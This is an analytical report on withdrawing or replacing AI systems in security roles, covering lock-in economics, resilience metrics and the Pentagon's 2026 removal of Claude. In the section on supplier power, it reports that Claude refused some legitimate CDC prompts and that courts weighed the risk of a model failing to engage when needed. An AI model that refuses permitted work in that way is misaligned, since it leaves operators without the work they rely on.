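# Whether AI systems in security roles can be withdrawn or replaced without losing capability

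## What it means to withdraw an AI system from a security role

Armed forces, intelligence services, police forces, banks and AI developers now use AI systems for part of their security work, including sorting intelligence reports, looking for flaws in software, watching networks for intruders and matching faces against watchlists. Each system eventually leaves service because the supplier retires the model, a government bans the supplier, a contract runs out or the system turns out to be unreliable. How well the organisation can then continue the work depends partly on the system and largely on choices the organisation made long before the withdrawal.

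Commercial AI suppliers routinely retire their models. An organisation that uses a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text, which can read, summarise and write) often sends requests to the supplier's computers instead of holding the model itself. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) points out that every request fails on the shutdown date. Suppliers give between two weeks' and a year's notice. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, retired its whole Claude 3 generation between October 2025 and April 2026, with 60 to 114 days' notice.

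### The basic terms

A security role is a task whose failure exposes people, systems or a state to attack, such as watching a bank's network for intruders. Whether an AI system is in a security role depends on the task, not the software. A model that translates canteen menus would enter a security role if an intelligence service used it to read intercepted messages.

Withdrawal means taking an AI system out of a role, with or without a substitute. A police force that switches off its face-matching software and puts nothing in its place has withdrawn it. The Pentagon withdrew Claude in 2026 when it ordered the system off its classified networks. Replacement means putting another system, or people, into the role, as when a bank swaps its intrusion detector for another supplier's.

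A fallback is whatever does the work while the main system is absent. It may be an older model, another supplier's model, simpler software, or analysts reading logs by hand. A fallback can be worth having even if it is much worse than the main system, because it limits the capability gap, which is the shortfall in performance from withdrawal until the replacement performs as well as the old system did.

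### Three separate losses

People who argue about whether an AI system is replaceable are often talking about different things. One is the model's performance: how many intrusions it catches, how many false alarms it raises and how accurately it summarises a report. Another is the prepared data, prompts (written instructions to the model), workflows and security approvals that the organisation has put in place around the model. The third is the staff's ability to do the work without the tool.

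When an AI system is replaced, installing a new model and getting it through security review take very different amounts of time. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* cites a source close to Palantir, the company whose software hosted Claude on military networks, who said that exchanging one model for another is simple. The source had some interest in making the change look easy, but the claim is plausible if it is limited to the model itself. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told the magazine that any substitute must pass security reviews before it can be used on a classified system. In her experience, even installing Microsoft Office takes months.

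Kahn also said that operators learn a particular model's weak spots by trial and error. After a change, they keep checking for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes different ones, so a replacement with the same average accuracy can still leave the organisation worse off for a while. Kahn studies how people over-trust machines, but this is a forecast, and Kahn did not quantify it.

### How dependence builds

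In an invented example, a network-defence centre has twelve analysts who can each examine 80 alerts a day, or 960 in total, and about 900 alerts come in. The centre starts a trial of an AI system that reads the same alerts and marks the suspicious ones. Because the analysts still read every alert, ending the trial would have no noticeable effect outside the centre.

If the trial goes well, engineers connect the system to the centre's logs, case files and access permissions, and security officers approve it for the protected network. Staff then begin to write their workflows for this one model. They adjust the prompts until the answers are right, set alarm thresholds to suit its scores, and perhaps fine-tune it, which means training it further on the centre's own data.

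Software changes show how these steps affect the work of leaving a model. Kim collected changes to publicly available code in which developers replaced a model that its supplier had retired. Where an application only sent prompts to the model, the median change added 6 lines of code in 2 files, compared with 63 lines where the model called other tools and 155 where it was fed documents from a searchable store. Fine-tuned applications needed 693 lines across 14 files, because a new base model makes the old fine-tuning useless. Only 62 of the roughly 3,900 changes involved fine-tuned applications, so the exact figure is uncertain, but a smaller sample that two people checked by hand showed the same steep rise. None of this code came from a security role, and line counts leave out the approvals that a classified network would also require.

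The rest of this account is reasoning, since code changes contain no information about staffing. Once the AI system works, a manager sees that twelve analysts are reading alerts it has already processed, and moves eight of them to other duties. Because alerts now take little work to process, the centre also installs more sensors and takes on more networks. Suppose it then receives 4,000 alerts a day, and the AI system passes 300 of them to the four remaining analysts. They can handle 320, so the workload appears manageable.

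If the centre withdraws the system, its four analysts can read 320 of the 4,000 alerts, or 8 percent. Calling back all eight colleagues raises that to 960, or 24 percent. This restores the centre's old staffing but nowhere near its old coverage, because the workload grew to match what the system could handle. The alternatives have probably become less usable too. Nobody has updated the old rule-based filter, the contract with the other supplier has lapsed, and recruits who joined after the change have never sorted alerts by hand. Deskilling, the loss of ability to do a task through reliance on a tool, would reduce the 24 percent further.

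Nobody in this story decided to become dependent on the AI system. Each step was sensible on its own, but each made the system harder to withdraw later, which nobody was planning to do.

Dependence on a particular model is not inevitable, and some of it is weaker than it looks. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe how their company, Verint, moved a customer-service question-answering system with 5.3 million chats a month off Claude 3 Haiku. They tested revised prompts on a shortlist of replacement models, but the old prompt carried over surprisingly well, and neither hand-written nor automatic revisions clearly beat it. Replacement can also get faster with practice. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the company Tursio took a couple of months to move to a new model the first time, then cut the job to a couple of weeks with a fixed routine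 built on a set of test cases.

Kim's figures are consistent with that, but they give less reason to think that developers learn to plan ahead. Among 85 projects that went through two or more retirements, the typical fix came 45 days after the first shutdown and 22 days after later ones. The share that waited until after the shutdown was 73 percent both times, though the sample is small enough to hide a modest change.

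### Switching costs and lock-in

Economists have studied switching costs since well before AI. A switching cost is the money, time and performance lost by changing systems. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) attributes these costs to investments that a buyer makes in one seller and would have to repeat for any other, such as learning a software package or completing the paperwork for a bank account. Large switching costs produce lock-in, in which an operator keeps a system it would otherwise leave. *Co-ordination and Lock-in* (Farrell and Klemperer) describes the resulting harm: customers stop responding when another supplier becomes better, whether or not the improvement was foreseeable.

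Sellers know this and compete hard for the first sale, offering low opening prices that they recover later. In the simplest models, the initial discount exactly repays the buyer for the high prices that follow. Klemperer thinks buyers usually do worse than that, but concedes that convincing evidence from real markets is scarce. For a security operator, it is doubtful even in principle that an early discount can make up for later losses, because the money saved does not undo a failure to detect an intruder years afterwards.

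Another difference is that the standard theory concerns a buyer who is free to stay, so high switching costs show up as inertia and higher bills. In many security cases somebody else makes the decision, such as a supplier that retires a model or a government that bans a vendor. The operator then cannot stay, and has to bear the switching costs all at once, on a date it did not choose.

Switching costs explain why an operator stays with one supplier, but not why the alternatives decline. The usual source on that is the economist W. Brian Arthur. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) starts with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Neither side is better, but once one gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone else has good reason to join it. After that, a small inducement to individual drivers will not get them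 to switch.

The formal model has two technologies, A and B, each of which improves as more people adopt it. Adopters arrive in random order, and each is equally likely to prefer A or B. If m people have already adopted A and n have adopted B, someone who prefers A gets a payoff of a + rm from A and b + rn from B, where a is larger than b and r is the gain from each earlier adoption. That person chooses B once n − m exceeds (a − b)/r. For example, if the preference for A is worth 10 units and each adoption adds 1, B needs a lead of more than 10. People who prefer B choose it too, so every newcomer from then on chooses B and its lead keeps growing. The same can happen with A, so which technology wins depends on who happened to arrive early.

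Arthur (1989) concludes in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that an economy can lock itself into a path that is not necessarily efficient, that nobody could have predicted from supply and demand, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies will not easily change. Economists call this path dependence, and how often it happens is disputed. The favourite example is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David presented as an inferior standard that won because it had an early start. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis rejected his account, and they also doubt that such effects matter much in general. Klemperer regards that broader doubt as a minority view.

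In Arthur's model, each adopter chooses once and keeps its choice. This fits a single defence ministry only loosely, but it fits better if the ministry's departments are treated as adopters choosing in turn. The first department pays for the security approval and writes the connectors to the data. The next finds that system ready to use, while its rivals are still waiting for approval. After enough departments have chosen, the rivals have no approvals, connectors or experienced users inside the organisation, even if they perform as well on any test. The ministry then loses capability if the supplier switches the system off, whether or not that system was the best choice.

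### Measuring lost capability

Resilience engineering, the study of how systems take damage and recover, has a simple measure for the size of such a hole. Bruneau and others introduced it in 2003 for communities struck by earthquakes, and Zobel (2010), in *Comparative Visualization of Predicted Disaster Resilience*, sets it out clearly. Let Q(t) be the performance of a system at time t, as a percentage of full performance. The loss is the area between the line at 100 and the curve of actual performance, from the moment of the disruption until recovery:

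loss = ∫ [100 − Q(t)] dt

If performance drops suddenly and recovers in a straight line, the loss is the area of a triangle, or half the drop times the recovery time. Suppose an agency withdraws an AI system and replaces it with a substitute that starts 20 points worse and improves steadily until it catches up after six months. The loss is ½ × 20 × 6 = 60 point-months. If the agency instead has no system for 18 days (0.6 months) and then returns to full performance at once, it loses all 100 points for that time, and the loss is 100 × 0.6 = 60 point-months, the same as with the substitute.

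Zobel's own concern was that a single number hides this difference, and that a manager might reasonably prefer one case to the other. In security the preference has a definite reason. Nobody times an earthquake for the week when the hospital is weakest, but an attacker can do exactly that. Imagine that the system detects intrusions, that it catches all of them at full performance, and that Q(t) is the percentage it catches at any moment. Over a year the two cases compare like this:

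| | 20-point drop, six-month recovery | Total outage of 18 days |
|---|---|---|
| Lost capability | 60 point-months | 60 point-months |
| Average performance over the year | 95% | 95% |
| Chance that an intrusion at a random moment succeeds | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that an intrusion at the worst moment succeeds | 20% | 100% |

The area of the drop in capability, meaning the loss added up over time, is enough to assess the risk from an attacker who strikes at random. But an attacker who can choose the day can strike when capability is lowest, so the depth of the drop then matters far more than the area.

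Duration still matters because attackers need time to prepare. An attacker who learns of the withdrawal only when it happens, and needs a month to prepare, would miss the 18-day outage but would find the slowly recovering system still almost 17 points down. Announcing the deadline in advance removes the protection of a short outage, since the attacker can prepare before it begins. An operator therefore needs to know how deep the gap is, how long it lasts, and who knows about it.

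The usual measure of resilience in computer security is still the area under a plot of performance over time, as *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) confirms in its survey of earlier work. *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* (Ligo, Kott and Linkov, 2021) observes that the same system scores worse when it is attacked harder, so the score mixes the quality of the defence with the strength of the attack. The paper suggests plotting performance against the attacker's cumulative effort instead. That would make two systems comparable, but defenders seldom have an estimate of this effort, and the paper leaves open how to measure resilience when nobody attacks.

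They also recommend measuring whether the mission succeeds, not just whether the software runs. In one military simulation they cite, an attack halved system performance but hardly affected the mission. Likewise, with AI, a 20-point fall in the quality of summaries may be harmless if analysts read the important documents anyway, while a 2-point fall in detection may be serious if the additional missed attacks all come from one capable adversary.

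### Four conditions for replaceability

To withdraw a system with only a small gap in capability, an operator needs a tested substitute, a way to move the system's data and interfaces, people who can cover the gap, and someone with both the authority and the time to make the switch.

Testing is the hard part of having a substitute ready. Casey and colleagues began with eleven models that had already passed their company's checks on bias, privacy, licensing and cost. They eliminated two that could not reliably produce the output format the product needed, three because the evidence did not show that they answered more accurately than the old model, and one that was too slow. The company chose two of the remaining models because no single one suited every region and every kind of file. Both did better than the model they replaced, so a replacement need not reduce capability. But only five of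 the eleven models were usable, and this was for customer service. On a classified network, a substitute also needs recertification, which is security and performance approval to run there.

A little early work on data and interfaces might be expected to help most. Some programs send their requests through a routing layer that can reach several suppliers' models, so the model can be changed in one place. Kim found that only 3 percent of migrations already had such a layer. Those migrations were small, with a median of 20 added lines, yet 70 percent still came after the shutdown date, about the same share as for other migrations. Portability reduces the work of switching models but does not prompt anyone to start.

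Withdrawal also depends on whether enough people can still do the work, at the volume that now arrives, until the substitute is ready. In the invented defence centre above, they could not. The *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of a voluntary AI risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that is now under revision, recommends, among other outcomes, that organisations consider workable alternatives that do not use AI. NIST's companion guidance adds redundant or backup systems to keep the function going. To some degree, an operator can rely more on one of these measures and less on another. If it can run the old and new systems side by side before shutting down the old one, its staff have a much smaller gap to cover. That is impossible when the old system disappears overnight.

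Engineers tend to forget that withdrawing an AI system also requires authority and time. NIST wants organisations to assign responsibility for switching off a misbehaving AI system, and to make sure that the people concerned understand it. If the security team can see that a system has to go, but only the procurement office can authorise a replacement and only an accreditation board can approve it for the network, a good substitute may sit unused for months.

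How much time an operator has to withdraw a system depends heavily on who forces the change. Kim estimates that 82 percent of moves away from retired models came after the shutdown date, though not all of those applications had broken, since many of the late changes mentioned no failure. The late share was between 86 and 98 percent for three Claude models with 60 to 76 days' notice, and about 13 percent for an OpenAI service with a year's notice. However, leaving that service also required a rewrite, which may have pushed developers to plan, and one OpenAI model with six months' notice still had a late share of 97 percent. Longer notice therefore helps if someone uses it. An exit plan, which is a written and tested procedure for leaving a supplier or system without interrupting the function, serves that purpose, and the operator has to write it while the old system is still running.

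## The Pentagon's removal of Claude, 2026

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave itself six months to stop using Claude. Anthropic was still selling the model and had repeatedly offered to help with a handover. The day after the order, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, so the Pentagon had to remove Claude from its intelligence work while relying on it in a war. The removal took a little over seven months.

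### How Claude reached the classified networks

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Through a partnership with Palantir, Anthropic was the first AI laboratory to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* (2026). From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers.

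Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it received a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from one of the company's two lawsuits over the ban. In June 2025 Claude obtained the highest cloud-security certification for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. A month later the department signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

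Much of the work ran through the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence and other data, which Palantir operates. According to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, analysts found and sorted satellite images and drone footage in Maven, which then passed data to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. Officials also often used Maven to prepare one-page briefs for their superiors, according to the report. Maven is an example of a platform layer, the software between users and AI models that holds the data, workflows and permissions. Analysts who used Claude often did so through Palantir's software.

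### The dispute and the deadline

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for unclassified work. The department wanted Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance law predated what AI now makes possible. The department answered that elected and appointed leaders decide how the military fights, and that no vendor should have a veto.

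At a meeting on 24 February, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat implied that Claude was too valuable to lose, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as a supply-chain risk.

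Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said Anthropic would keep supplying the department for no more than six months.

Court documents date the formal designation to 3 March, though news reports give different days. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, finished a four-page risk memo on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the determination the next day. His letter, also dated 3 March, reached Anthropic on 4 March. On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days. The appeals judges also used the 3 March date in an April order, reproduced in The Volokh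 Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Reports that put the designation in February use the date of Hegseth's post.

Hegseth's six-month deadline passed on 27 August and the 180-day deadline on 1 September. On 5 October the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, and it gave the same statement to MeriTalk, which published *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. That was 220 days after the original order and 34 days after the later deadline. The BBC could not establish why the removal ran late. The lawsuits do not obviously explain the delay. A California judge suspended one of the designations in March but expressly left the department free to move to other suppliers, and no court ordered it to keep Claude.

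Civilian agencies moved much faster. The General Services Administration immediately suspended Claude on its shared government AI service, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access, and Homeland Security's leaders called for firewall blocks. The Treasury removed Anthropic's models within a week. In many of these offices, Claude was probably a tool that staff opened when they wanted it, and an administrator can switch off such a tool in an afternoon. The court file contains no assessment of what the agencies lost by removing Claude. On 2 March, three days after the order, the Department of Health and Human Services told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which an agency with an exit plan would already have done.

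### What had to change besides the model

To produce one of those one-page briefs, an analyst asks about a site, and Maven gathers the relevant images and reports and sends them to the model with a prepared prompt. The analyst checks the draft before passing it up. Replacing the model means sending the same request to a different one. On a platform that already works with several models, the switch may take minutes.

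The Pentagon already had experience replacing one Claude model with the next. Anthropic delivered each Claude Gov model as a fixed copy that neither changed by itself nor accepted updates as ordinary software does, so to improve it, Anthropic had to train a new model that replaced it completely. Before each new model went into use, the department and its cloud providers ran security tests and their own evaluations, with prompts that imitated real work, and compared the results with earlier baselines and human answers. The department could apply much of the same procedure to another company's model, although the change would be larger.

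The prompts and workflows came next, because staff and contractors had written them around Claude's behaviour. The experiments described later test how well prompts transfer between models. Trade associations for government contractors told the California court that the ban had thrown workflows into disarray and that members would have to re-engineer products they sold to the government. The associations were supporting Anthropic and did not quantify the damage, but such re-engineering is a normal consequence of building a product on one model.

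Engineers also have to make sure that each data feed arrives in a form the new model can read, and that the model has permission to read it. On a classified network, getting permission may be harder than converting the data, since approval for one supplier's model to process a category of intelligence does not automatically extend to another's.

Many contractors first had difficulty finding where they used Claude. The rule that implements the ban in individual contracts forbids using the product "as part of the performance of the contract". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether this covers an accounting tool that runs on Claude, or Claude inside a third-party program that the contractor's whole staff uses. Contractors have received varying requests to certify that they do not use Claude. Some may remove Anthropic's products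 entirely because that is easier than working out which uses are banned.

Contractors expected recertification to be the slowest step. They estimated that it would take 12 to 18 months, two or three times the length of the phase-out. But Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90 percent of the work had moved off Claude and that everything in Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If he was right about Maven, the contractors' estimates were much too long for the Pentagon's most important platform.

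They may have been right about the usual procedure, but Vincent describes the migration as fast-tracked, and some of the substitutes had a head start. OpenAI already held a $200 million contract for unclassified work, and announced late on 27 February that it would put its models on the classified network. A supplier with no clearances would have had to begin with something like Anthropic's 18 months of vetting. The department may also have approved the substitutes quickly by checking them less. Nothing public shows whether it saved time by reducing waiting or testing, a difference that matters for security.

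Users also had to learn the weaknesses of ChatGPT and Grok, as Lauren Kahn had predicted. A former senior defence official told the BBC that people inside the department were concerned about moving from Anthropic to OpenAI and other tools.

Kahn told the BBC that the time the Pentagon needed was a sign that such systems are not "plug and play". That is probably true, but the seven months are an imperfect measure of the technical difficulty. The department was at war, its users liked Claude, and nobody appears to have faced consequences for missing the deadline. Some of the delay may have come from reluctance rather than engineering problems, and it is impossible to tell from the record how much.

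### Conflicting accounts of the change

By October several people had given differing accounts of the result. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, gave the most favourable account, saying on CBS that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's models with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

| Speaker and date | Account | What the speaker could know | What the speaker had at stake |
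|---|---|---|---|
| Emil Michael, 10 September (Vincent) | About 90 percent has moved, Maven did so months ago, and the change has "been great" | Presumably the department's progress reports, and users' opinions at second hand | He had negotiated with Anthropic and written the memo against it, and an appeals court was about to rule |
| The BBC's sources, speaking of late September (MyJoyOnline) | Claude is still in use for research, intelligence work and operations against Iran | What they saw or heard in their own part of the department's work | Several were anonymous, and some were contractors in the AI business |
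| Pentagon official, 5 October (MyJoyOnline) | Use has ceased | The department's own records | The department was late in carrying out its own order |
| Shyam Sankar, 11 October (Stan) | The models have already been replaced, with no operational impact | Which models Palantir's software calls, but only part of what happens to the results | His company sells the platform and advertises the ease of changing models |

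Michael and the BBC's sources could both be right. Michael was speaking about classified systems and conceded that roughly a tenth of the work remained. The BBC's sources said that Claude was embedded in Maven and that people in the department were still using Claude in the last week of September, but the BBC report does not date its last use inside Maven. Claude could have left Maven by the summer and stayed in use elsewhere. Or "transitioned" may have meant that a substitute was ready in Maven while some users stayed with the old model. If Claude was still doing Maven's work in late September, Michael was wrong, even though he was in a good position to know.

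It is also unclear whether his 90 percent is a share of systems, users or requests, which could each give a different figure. The last tenth might include the hardest cases, because organisations normally move the easy work first.

Military users had earlier called the substitutes worse than Claude. In September, Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Both reports could be accurate, because the early users were comparing an unfamiliar system with one they had spent a year learning, and the substitutes improved over the summer. However, Michael did not say which version of Claude the users were comparing with ChatGPT. A fixed copy of a model does not improve as its rivals do, so a new ChatGPT might well beat an old Claude without beating the version the Pentagon would have had if it had kept Claude.

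Sankar's claim of "no operational impact" is the strongest of all and the hardest for him to verify. Palantir can see whether its software runs and which models it calls, but it may not know whether an analyst missed something in August that Claude would have caught, and the analyst may not know either.

The claim is still plausible in a weaker form. For most of the seven months, the department had both Claude and at least one substitute available, which is close to running them in parallel. Users whose new tool failed could presumably go back to Claude, and the BBC's sources described them using it throughout the dispute. Under those conditions, the capability gap might be small even if the substitutes started out worse, but the Pentagon did not find out what would happen if Claude were withdrawn suddenly.

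Sankar also said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it with AI in four hours. If two weeks means ten eight-hour days, the work has fallen from 4,000 person-hours to four. These figures come from the system's seller and cover the whole system, not the language model alone. But if they are even roughly right, people could not have filled in for Claude at the pace the military had become used to, and keeping that pace depended on having another model ready.

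None of these speakers offered a measurement, such as the scores of Claude and its substitutes on the same tasks, or the share of briefs that analysts had to correct before and after the change. The Pentagon probably has such data, because it tests each model against a baseline before use. Until it publishes the results, the best evidence on lost capability is that no speaker has described a serious failure, and that evidence is weak because the work is classified.

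### Several models on one platform

In September, Michael said that, quite apart from the dispute, it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model". For example, he said, a supplier could fall behind its competitors and leave soldiers with a second-rate tool. He said the first priority is to have several models, because the leading one changes every month or even every week.

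The department had already begun, signing contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI, the developer of Grok. By May it had agreements with eight companies for classified work, according to Mail.ru's *Пентагон договорился с восемью компаниями о боевом применении ИИ-технологий*. Sankar said that people who build applications on the platform now choose among models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot retire a copy that a user already holds.

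Having several models protects the Pentagon against a single supplier that quits, falls behind or offends the government. But if everyone builds on the fastest of eight models and nobody tests the work on another, the department will again rely on one model, despite having contracts for the other seven. Michael does not mention that kind of testing in his remedy, although the migration must have forced some of it.

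While it was removing Claude, the Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme. Its planners now expect to keep the platform and treat the model as replaceable. That is sensible in one respect, because the platform made it feasible to replace the model in seven months. The data, the permissions and most of the users' screens did not have to move.

Most of the lock-in now comes from the platform, Maven, and probably did before. The Pentagon could send Claude's work to a different model because Maven stayed in place. To replace Maven, it would have to move the data feeds, permissions and workflows, retrain the users, and obtain security approval for the new platform and its connections. Some allies also use Maven to share intelligence with the United States, so they would have to move too or accept a break in sharing. This is close to the lock-in Arthur described.

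Palantir gains from this arrangement. Sankar said that the freedom to choose and switch models has been driving the company's commercial growth. When models are easy to exchange, their makers have to compete on price and quality, while customers who want to switch need a platform that lets them. A customer can therefore switch models easily and still find it hard to leave the platform. Nobody has tested how hard Maven would be to replace, so the strength of this lock-in is an inference. The experience of France's domestic intelligence service with Palantir offers some evidence.

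A model's usefulness can depend heavily on what it is connected to. An unnamed official in Vincent's report, who pays for Claude privately, said that 20 minutes with it at home produces as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing connections. GenAI.mil had no interface through which other software could use the models, would not let users build agents (programs that use a model to carry out a series of steps), and had no link to the official's inbox. This is one person's estimate about an unclassified platform, and part of the difference may come from the model. But a twelvefold gap is far larger than anyone in the dispute has suggested for a change from Claude to ChatGPT.

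### What a supplier can do to a system in use

The central question in the lawsuits was how much power Anthropic had over a model the military was already using. In a memo of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. He repeated the warning in a court declaration on 17 March. His next declaration, a week later, covered only the risk from future updates, and the government later told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that live access to deployed models was not its true concern.

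By then the evidence showed that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, change a delivered model or shut it down. The usage policy was a contractual promise, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it after delivery. This arrangement differs sharply from that of the models Kim studied, which ran on the suppliers' own computers, and from that of Anthropic's newest models, which went offline in June 2026. A government can largely remove the risk of a sudden cut-off by running its own copy of a model, but that copy will become outdated.

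Anthropic still had power over the model before delivery, because it decides in training what the model will refuse to do. The department could also point to two incidents. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it on a fix. After a military operation that media reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, an Anthropic executive reportedly questioned a software vendor about Claude's part in it. Before the ban, Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

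Michael added that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. No commander would want to depend on that call, but the company had no switch to enforce the rule.

Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) explains that the department designated Anthropic twice, under two statutes whose challenges go to different courts. The first statute protects military systems against an "adversary" who may sabotage them, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" them. On 27 August the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled that Anthropic did not fit this description. She reasoned that the law is aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. The government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black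 box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it could no longer trust the company.

Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair hearing. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude through ordinary contracting decisions, with Anthropic's cooperation. She rejected the government's methods, including Hegseth's order that military contractors cut all commercial ties with the company.

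Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, disagrees with Lin's decision. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, he argues that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses. This is a fair concern for any operator. If a system may refuse a task, the operator has to plan for refusals as it would for outages, and refusals are harder to foresee.

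The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, took that worry seriously. It was reviewing the other designation, made under a 2018 federal purchasing law that covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. In April the court declined to suspend the ban because it was unwilling to manage the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

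Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude's function when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. He therefore considered the risk a "certainty" despite the company's "noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" when needed, as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports. It also accepted Hegseth's wish for a clean break, since reviewing the department's systems one by one for acceptable uses of Claude would have been slow, costly and uncertain. It found no retaliation because it believed the department had acted over a contract term, not Anthropic's opinions.

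In one court, Lin accepted that Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy by technical means, while in the other, Katsas wrote that it could enforce its restrictions through training. These can both be true, because Anthropic cannot control a copy it has already delivered but can train a refusal into the next one. Lin thought the department's own tests addressed the risk of such a refusal, since the department tries out every new model and decides when to install it. A test may well miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances, but this is equally true of the models that replaced Claude.

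Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a related objection in her dissent, reading "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it to cover only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor with lawful restrictions that the government dislikes must give them up or risk being officially labelled a security threat. National Law Review also notes that the ruling could reach a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying, or one that can send out updates. Most AI suppliers can do both, and all the leading ones train their models to refuse some requests. The majority's test therefore does little to distinguish Claude from its substitutes, and leaves the Secretary to make that distinction.

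The Pentagon's new contracts do not fully avoid the problem either. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced his company's agreement, he said it included a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. He added that the department already reflected both principles in law and policy. If so, the old and new suppliers differ in practice less in what the model may do than in who decides doubtful cases.

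The litigation has continued since the Pentagon removed Claude. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the three judges or by the full D.C. Circuit. It argued that the ruling extends a law against hostile foreign actors to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. By 5 December no decision or settlement had been reported.

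## The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026

On 12 June 2026, customers who used Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic's newest models, over the internet lost access to both in one evening because of a government order. They had no transition period and no copies of their own. The Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude, and it ran its own copies, which Anthropic could not switch off.

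Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was on general sale, with strong filters against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and only a small number of vetted organisations could use it, for defensive security work.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was an export control, a restriction on giving technology to foreigners. *Top-Tier AI Forced to Shut Down 3 Days After Launch* (Lee, 2026) describes the letter, which Reuters obtained. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to block both models for all foreign nationals in all locations, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Blocking foreign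 internet addresses would not have been enough, since an address does not reveal citizenship. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Outlook Business reported that Anthropic said it had roughly 90 minutes to comply. That night the programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The first failure came at 9:59 p.m. (Willison, 2026), more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived at 5:21. Either the 90 minutes started later than 5:21 or the shutdown ran past the deadline.

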